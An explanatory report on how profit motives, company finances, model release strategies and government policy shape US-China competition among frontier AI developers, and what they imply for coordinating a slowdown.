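# Profit motives in US-China AI competition and what they mean for coordination

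## Who is competing, and what would count as a profit motive?

Companies in the United States and China develop most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They sell similar products, such as chatbots, coding assistants and access to models for other businesses, and compete for many of the same customers abroad. Both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military power. Some people who build it think it is dangerous enough to slow down. Hajdari reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to help "pace" the industry.

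Whether Chinese companies would also slow down depends partly on what the competitors want, and a common answer is that they all want money. Some people who accept this answer conclude that the competitors can strike a bargain, as business rivals often do, while others conclude that no one chasing a fortune will give up a lead.

### The companies and their governments

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The main American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (currently Muse). In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

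In China, the best-known specialists are DeepSeek; Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which makes the GLM models; and MiniMax. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao assistant. Other firms, including the phone maker Xiaomi, are at times near the top of the rankings.

Google and Meta in the US, and Alibaba and ByteDance in China, have large older businesses that can pay for AI research through lean years. OpenAI and Anthropic in the US, and Moonshot and MiniMax in China, have to raise money from outside investors, which makes them more sensitive to what those investors expect.

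All of these companies need compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that trains and runs AI models. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. American export controls, which require a licence to supply advanced chips to China, account for part of the difference.

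The companies also differ in how they release their models. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download, run and adapt the model. Most leading American models are closed, which means that they stay on their owners' computers and customers pay to use them. Some developers restrict how their published weights can be used, and the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) reserves the term "fully open" for models under a recognised open-source licence.

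Distillation is a cheaper way to make a good model. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model can gain some of the stronger model's ability. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this to Claude on a large scale. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that distillation only partly explains Chinese progress, since the same companies publish technical reports with innovations that American AI leaders recognise as real.

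Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most mental work, though companies define it differently. Many American developers name it as their goal. Chinese executives mention it less, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu.

The two governments compete mainly through rules, money and diplomacy. The US government controls chip exports and promotes American AI abroad. The Chinese government steers companies towards using AI across industry, and reviews models for safety and content before release. Both governments sometimes act against their companies' wishes.

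### How large is the gap?

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting the days since a closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so Chinese models lead among those that anyone can download.

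The size of the gap depends heavily on when it is measured. Raschka's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. On 23 October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could already use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service. Measured on that date, the gap was 52 days.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry estimated that the best open-weight model at such tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. The same model can also look much further behind on one kind of test than on another. Raschka puts Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 95 days behind on general ability at its release, but when British and American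 government institutes tested its hacking skills in July, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Estimates of the gap also depend on what researchers compare. Some compare open models with closed ones, while others compare Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons differ because Chinese companies keep some models closed and American companies publish some weights. Epoch AI compared the countries and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

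The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. In *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks compiled after January 2025, open models trailed by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Estimates also vary by who is measuring. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, in a technical paper that the US think tank CFR quotes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put V4 Pro about eight months behind, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

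Headlines about near-parity can mislead, because a lead of a few per cent can represent months of work. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Hajdari cites, had the top American model only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March. Epoch AI calculated that the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026 was four months, or 8 points on its index, where the leaders scored just under 160.

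These figures don't cover models that companies have built but not released, where the American lead may well be longer. The gap matters for coordination because it roughly indicates how much of its lead a company would lose by pausing alone. If its followers kept their pace, a leader that paused for three months would lose its whole lead in general ability on Raschka's figure, and about half of its lead in cybersecurity on Barry's.

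### What "profit motive" can mean

Profit, strictly defined, is revenue minus costs. A company trying to maximize this year's profit would train fewer new models, because training is expensive, and sell the ones it already had. It might welcome an agreement under which everyone trained less.

People who say AI companies are chasing profit usually mean that the companies are chasing revenue growth. The companies want more customers paying more each year, even if they lose money now, in the hope of profit later. Growth also attracts investors, who fund the next model. For this reason, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long contest between open and closed models will depend more on economics than on ability.

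Valuation, the price investors put on a whole company, is a separate reward. It depends on expectations, so it can rise while the company loses money, and it could fall on news that better models will be delayed. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that the two countries differ in this respect. American capital markets gave OpenAI a high valuation on limited revenue. Chinese industrial policy subsidises whole sectors, which builds capacity but creates so much competition that profits and share prices suffer; total profits in China's electric-car industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. In January 2026 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla alone. Chinese founders have less to gain from investors' enthusiasm than American founders do, but they still have some incentive to seek it, and 286 Chinese companies have listed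 on US exchanges.

A company can also give up revenue now to gain market share. Chinese developers give models away, hope that programmers will build on them, and sell hosting and support to those who do. The low price attracts users. David Edelman, a former White House official, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that American companies privately admit to using Chinese models they feel uneasy about, because they cost about 5% as much as American ones.

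Finally, a company may want money as a means. Edelman points out that the founding documents of some American developers give building AGI, or building it safely, as the company's purpose. On that account, the company wants revenue to buy the chips it needs for its mission. Outsiders would find this very hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial ambition, since both lead a company to raise as much as it can and spend it on compute. The difference shows only when the mission costs money, for instance when a company holds back a model that it could sell. But a mission may also be a reason to hurry, and no compensation would remove that reason for a developer who believes that the first AGI must be in careful hands.

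Some motives have little to do with commerce. Officials want military and intelligence advantages and to deny them to the other side. Prestige matters to governments and researchers. Scientific ambition is probably part of why people such as Liang talk about AGI in a market that mostly rewards cheaper applications. These motives mix with the commercial ones. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to promote American AI products and to describe rival national efforts as a waste of money, according to a Reuters report that Hajdari cites. The purpose of this government sales effort was at least partly strategic.

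### Three claims that often travel together

The argument from profit to coordination combines three claims. Each could be true while the others are false, and different evidence bears on each.

*Companies in both countries respond to similar commercial incentives.* The best evidence would come from comparing US and Chinese companies in similar market positions. If position matters more than nationality, a company that is behind should give its models away to win users, then start charging once it has something people will pay for. There are signs of this. Meta became known in AI for its downloadable Llama models, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is likewise listed as available only through Alibaba. OpenAI and Google, which charge for their best models, have published the weights of weaker ones.

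Differences in behaviour are weaker evidence against the claim than they look, because Chinese developers have far fewer chips. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, contrasts American companies' focus on AGI with Chinese companies' focus on using AI in factories, hospitals and phones. But two companies with the same motive would behave differently if one of them could not buy the equipment. The behaviour of a Chinese developer with plenty of compute would be a better test of motive.

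*Those incentives, more than rivalry between the states, drive the competition.* Cases where commercial interests and state policy conflict help in assessing this claim, and chips are the clearest example. The US government restricted sales that Nvidia, the leading chip designer, wanted to make. When it relaxed the rules for one advanced chip, the H200, the Chinese government limited imports to protect China's own chip industry, even though Chinese AI developers were short of compute. Each government was willing to harm its own companies' commercial interests for a national goal.

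That shows that states can overrule commerce, but not that they set the pace from day to day. Chan describes a race among American developers to reach AGI first, and thinks this race drives their enormous spending on data centres. If so, much of the spending would continue even if China had no AI industry. Better evidence would be whether companies bring forward releases and investments in response to a competitor at home, a competitor abroad or a request from officials. Their internal documents would also help, where courts or regulators make them public.

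The claim that coordination is therefore easier, or harder, does not follow from the other two claims. Companies that share a profit motive sometimes form cartels, and members of cartels often cheat. The United States and the Soviet Union had almost no market in common and still agreed to limit nuclear weapons. Coordination depends on whether each party would be better off holding back if the others did the same, and whether it could find out in time if they did not. A shared interest in revenue might help, because a rule that binds every competitor leaves none of them at a disadvantage and because lost revenue can be compensated with money. It might also hurt, if customers moved to a company outside the agreement.

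The evidence for this last claim has to come from past cases of restraint. These show what companies did when a rule bound all of them, what they did when only one held back, and whether the two governments kept their promises to each other. The July petition is a small piece of this evidence, since the employees who signed it wanted a slower pace and took that request to the government.

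## How do American and Chinese AI companies earn money?

AI developers in both countries mostly earn money by selling subscriptions or charging for each use of a model, and most spend more than they take in. Their finances became easier to compare in 2026, because companies listed on a stock market must publish accounts. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January, and Anthropic listed in New York in November. OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek are still private, so most figures for them come from press reports.

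### Revenue, costs and losses

Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company blames the loss mainly on expensive compute bought under short-term contracts. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for notes that convert into shares, because their recorded value rose with the value of the company. The operating loss is a better guide to the business, though it includes $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity.

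OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, was $10.9 billion, so it spent at least two dollars for every dollar it earned.

The Chinese companies are far smaller. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of RMB 954 million, five times its revenue in the same period of 2025, and a loss of RMB 2.07 billion. Reuters reported that MiniMax's revenue almost quadrupled to $116.6 million and that the company lost $358 million.

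| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July to September | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $567 million |
| OpenAI | July to September | About $10 billion | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion |
| Z.ai | January to June | RMB 954 million (about $142 million) | Net loss of RMB 2.07 billion (about $308 million) |
| MiniMax | January to June | $116.6 million | Net loss of $358 million |

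Z.ai's revenue averaged about $71 million a quarter in the first half of the year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was roughly 240 times as large, but Anthropic grew quickly between the two periods. *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) puts Anthropic's first-half revenue at $16.3 billion, about 115 times Z.ai's.

Press reports often give annualized revenue instead, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The Standard (2026) put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. A quarter at that pace would bring in $16.3 billion, and its actual revenue for July to September was only a little higher. Either growth slowed sharply after July, or the annualized figure overstated revenue compared with the accounts. Annualized figures for other private companies deserve the same caution.

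Z.ai's and MiniMax's accounts are the most detailed available, but they are a poor guide to how much Chinese companies as a whole spend on AI. Zhao (2026), in *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*, estimates that ByteDance invested $21 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, and Alibaba announced a three-year plan worth RMB 380 billion (about $53 billion) in February 2025. Investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion by October 2026, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026). DeepSeek, which belongs to a hedge fund, was raising between RMB 80 billion and RMB 100 billion (about $12 billion to $15 billion) from a group led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

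### Reading motives from the accounts

Z.ai spent about 2.2 times its revenue on research and development (R&D) in the first half of 2026. MiniMax reported R&D spending of $296.9 million, about 2.5 times its revenue. Neither company, then, is trying to maximize this year's profit.

A high ratio of R&D spending to revenue is not a reliable sign that a company cares more about AGI than about money. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent 8.4 yuan on R&D for every yuan of revenue. The ratio fell by almost three quarters in a year because revenue grew fivefold while R&D spending grew by a third, so the fall doesn't suggest that Z.ai's managers became less interested in AGI.

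The ratio of spending to revenue mostly reflects a company's size, because training a model near the frontier is expensive however many customers it attracts. Z.ai's total costs were about 3.3 yuan per yuan of revenue in the first half of the year, while Anthropic spent $1.03 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. But Anthropic's costs that quarter were about 75 times Z.ai's average quarterly costs.

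Readers also can't tell from a developer's accounts whether it wants AGI for the revenue or wants revenue to fund AGI. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its peers abroad agreed and the agreement could be enforced. As Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes, critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Its accounts that month could have been the same whether it was sincere or cynical.

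The companies' accounts are better evidence of how much each depends on growth. Z.ai held RMB 3.99 billion in cash at the end of June, enough to cover about a year of losses at the first-half rate, so it has to keep raising money from investors or lenders. Anthropic has plenty of money for now, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But it has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years' revenue at the third-quarter rate. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), about $70 billion of that is due within twelve months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its sales grow several times over or investors provide the difference.

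### From a better model to a bigger budget

Companies in both countries rely on the same sequence. A developer trains a model that can do tasks its previous model could not. Customers pay more for these tasks than for simple ones and give the model more work. Rising revenue then attracts investors, whose money pays for the next model.

Z.ai expresses commercial value as a formula: "AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale". A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word, and developers usually bill customers by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. The upper bound of intelligence is the hardest work the model can do, which determines how much a token can be worth. Token consumption is how much customers use the model. Z.ai says the same number of tokens can be worth several orders of magnitude more when a model repairs a security flaw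 in a running system than when it chats.

Z.ai describes a progression of products from chat through coding, agents and "co-work" to autonomous AI, with each step depending on a technical threshold. Coding became a business because anyone can check whether a program runs. An agent has to plan a long task and recover from its own errors, and co-work requires results good enough that a professional would review them instead of starting again. Z.ai compares chat with a search market of about $100 billion, coding with $500 billion of spending on software development, and co-work with $5 trillion of spending on office work. These are its own rough figures, and it warns investors not to rely on them. The figures are also based on what employers now spend on such work, and AI companies would collect much less because employers buy AI partly to reduce that spending.

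Z.ai's revenue has changed in the way the formula suggests. In the first half of 2025, 84.8% of it came from installing models on customers' own computers, usually for one-off licence and project fees. A year later, 86.5% came from customers who reached its models over the internet and mostly paid for each use. Most of the change came from growth in this online revenue, which rose from RMB 29 million to RMB 825 million. Revenue from installed models fell from RMB 162 million to RMB 129 million after Z.ai deliberately cut back its licensing business.

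Customers were also willing to pay more. Z.ai reports that its average price for pay-per-use access roughly doubled between the start of the year and late August, while usage grew more than fortyfold. MiniMax has also come to rely more on its platform for programmers and business customers, which brought in 63.4% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 30.3% a year earlier. Its consumer apps brought in the rest.

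Anthropic came to rely on business customers earlier than Z.ai and MiniMax did. The investment firm InterCapital estimates in *Meet the Father of Claude* that these customers provide about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, whereas OpenAI earns mostly from consumers. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) credit Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, with making the company the clear winner in earning money from AI. Anthropic, Z.ai and MiniMax all specialize in AI and have no large older business, and all three have come to depend on selling access to businesses and programmers. This supports the claim that companies in similar positions respond to similar incentives in both countries.

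The formula leaves out competitors. If several developers sell equally good models, they have to cut prices, and their customers keep most of the benefit. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days in July after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Z.ai's lead had shrunk, although its models were as capable as before. A developer in this market has to keep improving its models to keep its prices from falling.

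Customers may also find that a more capable model doesn't save them enough money. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after the companies invested in AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

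Z.ai also tells investors that every sharp rise in its revenue came after a model improved. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company released six versions of its main model in about eleven months, so almost any rise in revenue would have come soon after a release.

### Why Chinese companies charge and earn less

In July 2026, a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. These prices, which Gordon collected, overstate the savings when a cheaper model needs more tokens or attempts to finish a task. Still, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that it had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models.

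Chinese developers have less money and fewer advanced chips than American ones. By Zhao's figures, American AI start-ups received about $109.1 billion in private investment in 2024 and Chinese ones about $9.3 billion. Grace Shao, an analyst whom Gordon interviewed, says Chinese developers are short of compute, capital and talent, and therefore careful with all three. This has made them good at running models cheaply. Z.ai now runs its models for customers on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and reports that its cost per token fell by 80% in the first eight months of 2026. Electricity is also cheaper in China than in many parts of the United States.

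Competition inside China keeps prices down. The Standard reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot have been cutting theirs. Consumers are especially hard to charge. ChatGPT's standard subscription launched at $20 a month, but ByteDance has never charged for its Doubao assistant, and the search company Baidu stopped charging for its chatbot in April 2025. Zhao explains that these companies want users more than fees, because they can earn from advertising, cloud services and business customers. A specialist such as Z.ai has no advertising business to support a free chatbot, so it has one more reason to sell to programmers.

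Chinese businesses also spend much less on software. Zhao puts the total for 2024 at $61.8 billion in China and $368.5 billion in the United States, or about $84 and $2,284 per employed person. In *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, an extract from their book on Chinese business, Ngai and Leung (2026) put the American market at $237 billion and the Chinese market at about a quarter of that. The two estimates evidently count different things, but in both the Chinese market is several times smaller. One reason, according to Jun Xu, an investor Ngai and Leung quote, is that Chinese office salaries are lower, which also limits what customers will pay for an AI worker in place of a human one.

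Chinese developers have good reason to look for customers abroad. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside China, according to Zhao, largely from apps such as Talkie, where people chat with fictional characters. In one week of July 2026, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can choose among many models. OpenRouter's users are not typical of all businesses, but American and Chinese developers are clearly competing for some of the same customers.

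Gordon reports that the low prices are also a bid for market share. Z.ai's accounts show that, after paying to run its models, it keeps about 25% of what pay-per-use customers spend, up from nothing a year earlier. Its prices therefore cover the cost of serving customers, but not its research. At its overall margin of 26.4%, Z.ai would need revenue of about RMB 8.1 billion every six months to pay for its R&D, more than eight times its actual revenue. Analysts expect revenue of RMB 5 billion in 2026 and an adjusted profit by 2028, according to a J.P. Morgan note cited by The Standard.

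### Giving models away to sell services

Publishing their models' weights makes it harder for Chinese developers to raise prices. Any company with suitable chips can then run the model and sell access to it. That company pays for hardware and electricity but not for the research, so it can undercut the developer.

Developers release open models anyway because they expect to gain more than they lose. Programmers who try a free model may later pay for the developer's own service, which often gets new models first, as Moonshot's did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Wide use also helps research. Z.ai calls the reach of open release "a prerequisite" for getting the feedback from real tasks that it needs to train its next model.

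Open weights also reassure customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company. Airbnb told *Fortune* that the few Chinese models it used were all open and ran through approved American providers. Governments that want AI under their own control can run an open model on their own computers, and Z.ai is seeking their business. It announced GLM-5.2 in June 2026, days after American officials had briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's best models. In the announcement post, Z.ai argued that the most advanced AI should not belong to only a few people or be subject to sudden withdrawal.

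The drawback is that developers don't always earn money when people use their models. When Airbnb runs a Chinese model through an American provider, it pays that provider, and the developer may receive nothing. Together with low prices, this helps explain why Chinese developers earn so little even though their models are so popular on OpenRouter.

Z.ai's pay-per-use revenue grew about 28-fold in a year while it was publishing its models' weights, so giving models away did not prevent fast growth. Open weights may not have caused that growth, since Anthropic also grew very quickly with closed models. Some founders plan to publish weights only temporarily. Chloe Fang, founder of an AI image and video company, told Ngai and Leung that Chinese companies use open models as a "global hook" to attract users and then release better closed ones.

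### Do Chinese companies want applications instead of AGI?

Ngai and Leung and Kyle Chan of Brookings contrast American companies' pursuit of AGI with Chinese companies' efforts to use AI across industry, and Zhao largely agrees. On this view, the two countries' companies are hardly pursuing the same goal, and slower progress in frontier AI would do little harm to the Chinese companies.

The Chinese start-up 01.AI began by training its own large models in 2023 but soon turned to selling AI agents for jobs such as procurement and logistics. Zhao reports that 67% of Chinese industrial companies use AI in production, against 34% of comparable American ones. These survey figures cover companies that use AI, so they reveal little about the aims of the few that train the most capable models.

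Z.ai is one of those few, and it describes its aims in much the same terms as its American rivals. It tells investors that AGI should equal the sum of human intelligence and eventually produce discoveries as original as the theory of relativity. Its technical goal is "Fully Self Training", in which each GLM model would build the training tasks for the next. The company calls this recursive self-improvement and says that early forms of it appeared in the first half of 2026, although many engineers are still involved. Anthropic has a similar plan, according to Mowshowitz (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document that Anthropic filed before its listing, he concludes that the company's core business strategy is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

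Companies have reason to exaggerate when they write for investors, so Z.ai's spending is better evidence than what it tells them. It has moved away from installing models for individual customers, which is work one would expect from a company that cared mainly about applications. Its agents for businesses, the closest thing it has to finished applications, brought in only 5.8% of revenue. It spent more than twice its revenue on R&D and attributes the latest increase in that spending to model training.

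The description doesn't fit American companies any better. Anthropic sells a coding application and earns most of its money from businesses that use its models for ordinary work. Both companies use money from applications to fund their work on more general AI, and that money runs out if customers don't find the models useful along the way.

Z.ai does not represent all Chinese AI companies. MiniMax still earns more than a third of its revenue from consumer apps, and ByteDance and Alibaba have other businesses to protect. Z.ai also warns investors that AGI is at an early stage and may not arrive. But a Chinese company can have the same ambition as an American one despite having far less money, and shortages explain much of what looks like a difference in aims. Z.ai, at least, does want AGI, so a lack of interest in AGI would not lead it to accept a slowdown.

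### Stock market listings and the pressure to release

The Chinese AI developers Z.ai and MiniMax went public within days of each other in January 2026. Z.ai raised about $558 million and MiniMax about $619 million. MiniMax's shares nearly doubled on the first day, and in July the company raised another HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) from shares and bonds. The American listings were much larger. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

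Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They began trading on 19 November at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

More listings are likely in 2027. Moonshot aims to list in Hong Kong early in the year, and investors are betting that DeepSeek will follow. Brookhart and colleagues write that OpenAI has reportedly put off its listing until 2027.

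Chinese founders can gain a great deal from investors' enthusiasm, even though their companies are smaller. At its peak, Z.ai was worth more than HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion), or about 450 times its annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's highest valuation on its first day of trading was about 30 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter. American markets do reward AI companies more in total, as CSIS argues, but at these valuations investors were paying far more for each dollar of Z.ai's revenue.

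Such valuations make it costly to release a model late. Z.ai's shares soared after it released GLM-5.2 in June, then fell by 40% in two days in July because Moonshot had released a better model. Z.ai therefore has a strong reason to have its next model ready, since it may need to sell more shares to pay for research and would get less money for them at a low price. Moonshot has a similar reason to release impressive models in the months before it lists.

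Regular reporting may add to this pressure. Z.ai and MiniMax publish results every six months, and American listed companies generally do so every quarter. If a developer holds back a model for more safety testing, its accounts can show the lost sales within three months but would never show an accident that the testing prevented. Managers who want good quarterly results could therefore be tempted to release early.

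This risk is plausible, but the evidence for it is still thin. Anthropic has been public for only about two weeks and has not yet reported quarterly results as a listed company. Investors could also slow development. Forrester, in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, argues that a listing would force Anthropic to choose between pursuing its plans for new technology, perhaps at a loss, and delivering results for shareholders. Shareholders who preferred profit might ask for less spending on training.

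A company that lists its shares must also describe its risks in public. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz thinks the company still played down both the danger and what it would be willing to sacrifice for safety. He also reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic would slow frontier AI development only together with the rest of the industry.

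Anthropic has some protection from impatient shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that generally elects most of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them.

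These arrangements limit what shareholders can order the company to do, but the company still needs to raise money and its employees still benefit from a higher share price. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that staff were allowed to sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so the value of most of their holdings still depends on how the company performs.

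## What do the two governments want from AI?

An AI company's leaders can set its pace only within the limits their government allows. Officials have their own aims, some unrelated to revenue, so the US or Chinese government could still reject an agreement that suited every company.

### China's plans

In 2017 the Chinese government published its first national AI strategy, the New Generation AI Development Plan, to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Since then the government has written mostly about putting AI to use. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology for the whole economy and are not aiming for AGI.

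In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, announced the AI Plus initiative, which aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 (State Council, 2025). Its instructions to ministries and provinces cover areas from crop breeding to elder care and city planning, and they do not mention AGI. They support research on new model designs and very large computing clusters, which would also help frontier developers. But China could meet the adoption targets with models several months behind the best American ones.

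China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by China specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. One clause encourages developers to explore paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that translators disagree about. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) translates it as AGI, and calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention it. Johanna Costigan, also in the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose AI", because the Chinese phrase describes how many uses a tool has, while American definitions of AGI usually compare a system with a human mind. A participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* says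 the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. If so, the clause is not much of a change in policy.

Costigan also points out that the government's annual work report for 2026 left out AGI. Officials seem to regard AGI as a longer-term goal, to pursue while they get economic value from existing AI.

These documents are better evidence of Beijing's priorities than of its secret intentions. Provincial governors learn from them that Beijing wants AI in factories and hospitals, and have little reason to care which company leads a benchmark. But in 2026 officials also supported companies that pursue AGI, without naming AGI in a plan.

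### American aims

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Only one country can dominate, so this aim, taken literally, leaves less room for a bargain than a target such as 90% adoption, which both countries could reach.

Chorzempa, who quotes that phrase, thinks the two governments have more in common than it suggests. The Chinese plan also uses the language of combat, with calls to "storm heavily fortified positions" and to win the initiative in international competition. Both governments want to accelerate the development and use of AI, and both favour open models despite the safety risks. They disagree most about what the state should do. American officials mainly want to remove rules they see as obstacles. Chinese officials want the state to help build a domestic supply of chips, a national computing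 network and a market for data.

The US government has since asked for some safety measures as well. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name covers ordinary AI too, because an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" (the law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

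Outside auditors could find out whether a company follows its own safety rules, which neither investors nor rivals can easily check now. But a company could set up a safety team, pay an auditor and keep training models as fast as before. And all six companies are American, so the accord does nothing to reassure them about their Chinese competitors.

### What officials can do to a company

Chinese developers have to file a model with regulators for a security assessment before offering it to the public. This gives officials a say over releases, but much less say over models that a company trains and uses only internally.

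Officials also control how companies raise money. Regulators treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one, so a mainland company needs their approval first. Gordon (2026) writes in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* that this approval could be hard to get for companies in strategic technologies. "National champions" tend to list on the mainland instead, at least at first. DeepSeek, unlike Moonshot, is aiming to list in Shanghai.

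Both governments also restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that China's main economic planning agency told the developers Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun in late April not to accept American capital without clearance. Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus had alarmed officials. The US government had already barred American investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies in January 2025. A start-up such as Moonshot therefore has fewer potential investors and more reason to accept money from the Chinese state.

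The state has a lot of money to offer AI companies. Lazarus cites the data company PitchBook, which counted fewer than ten AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture fund whose main targets include AI for robots and other machines.

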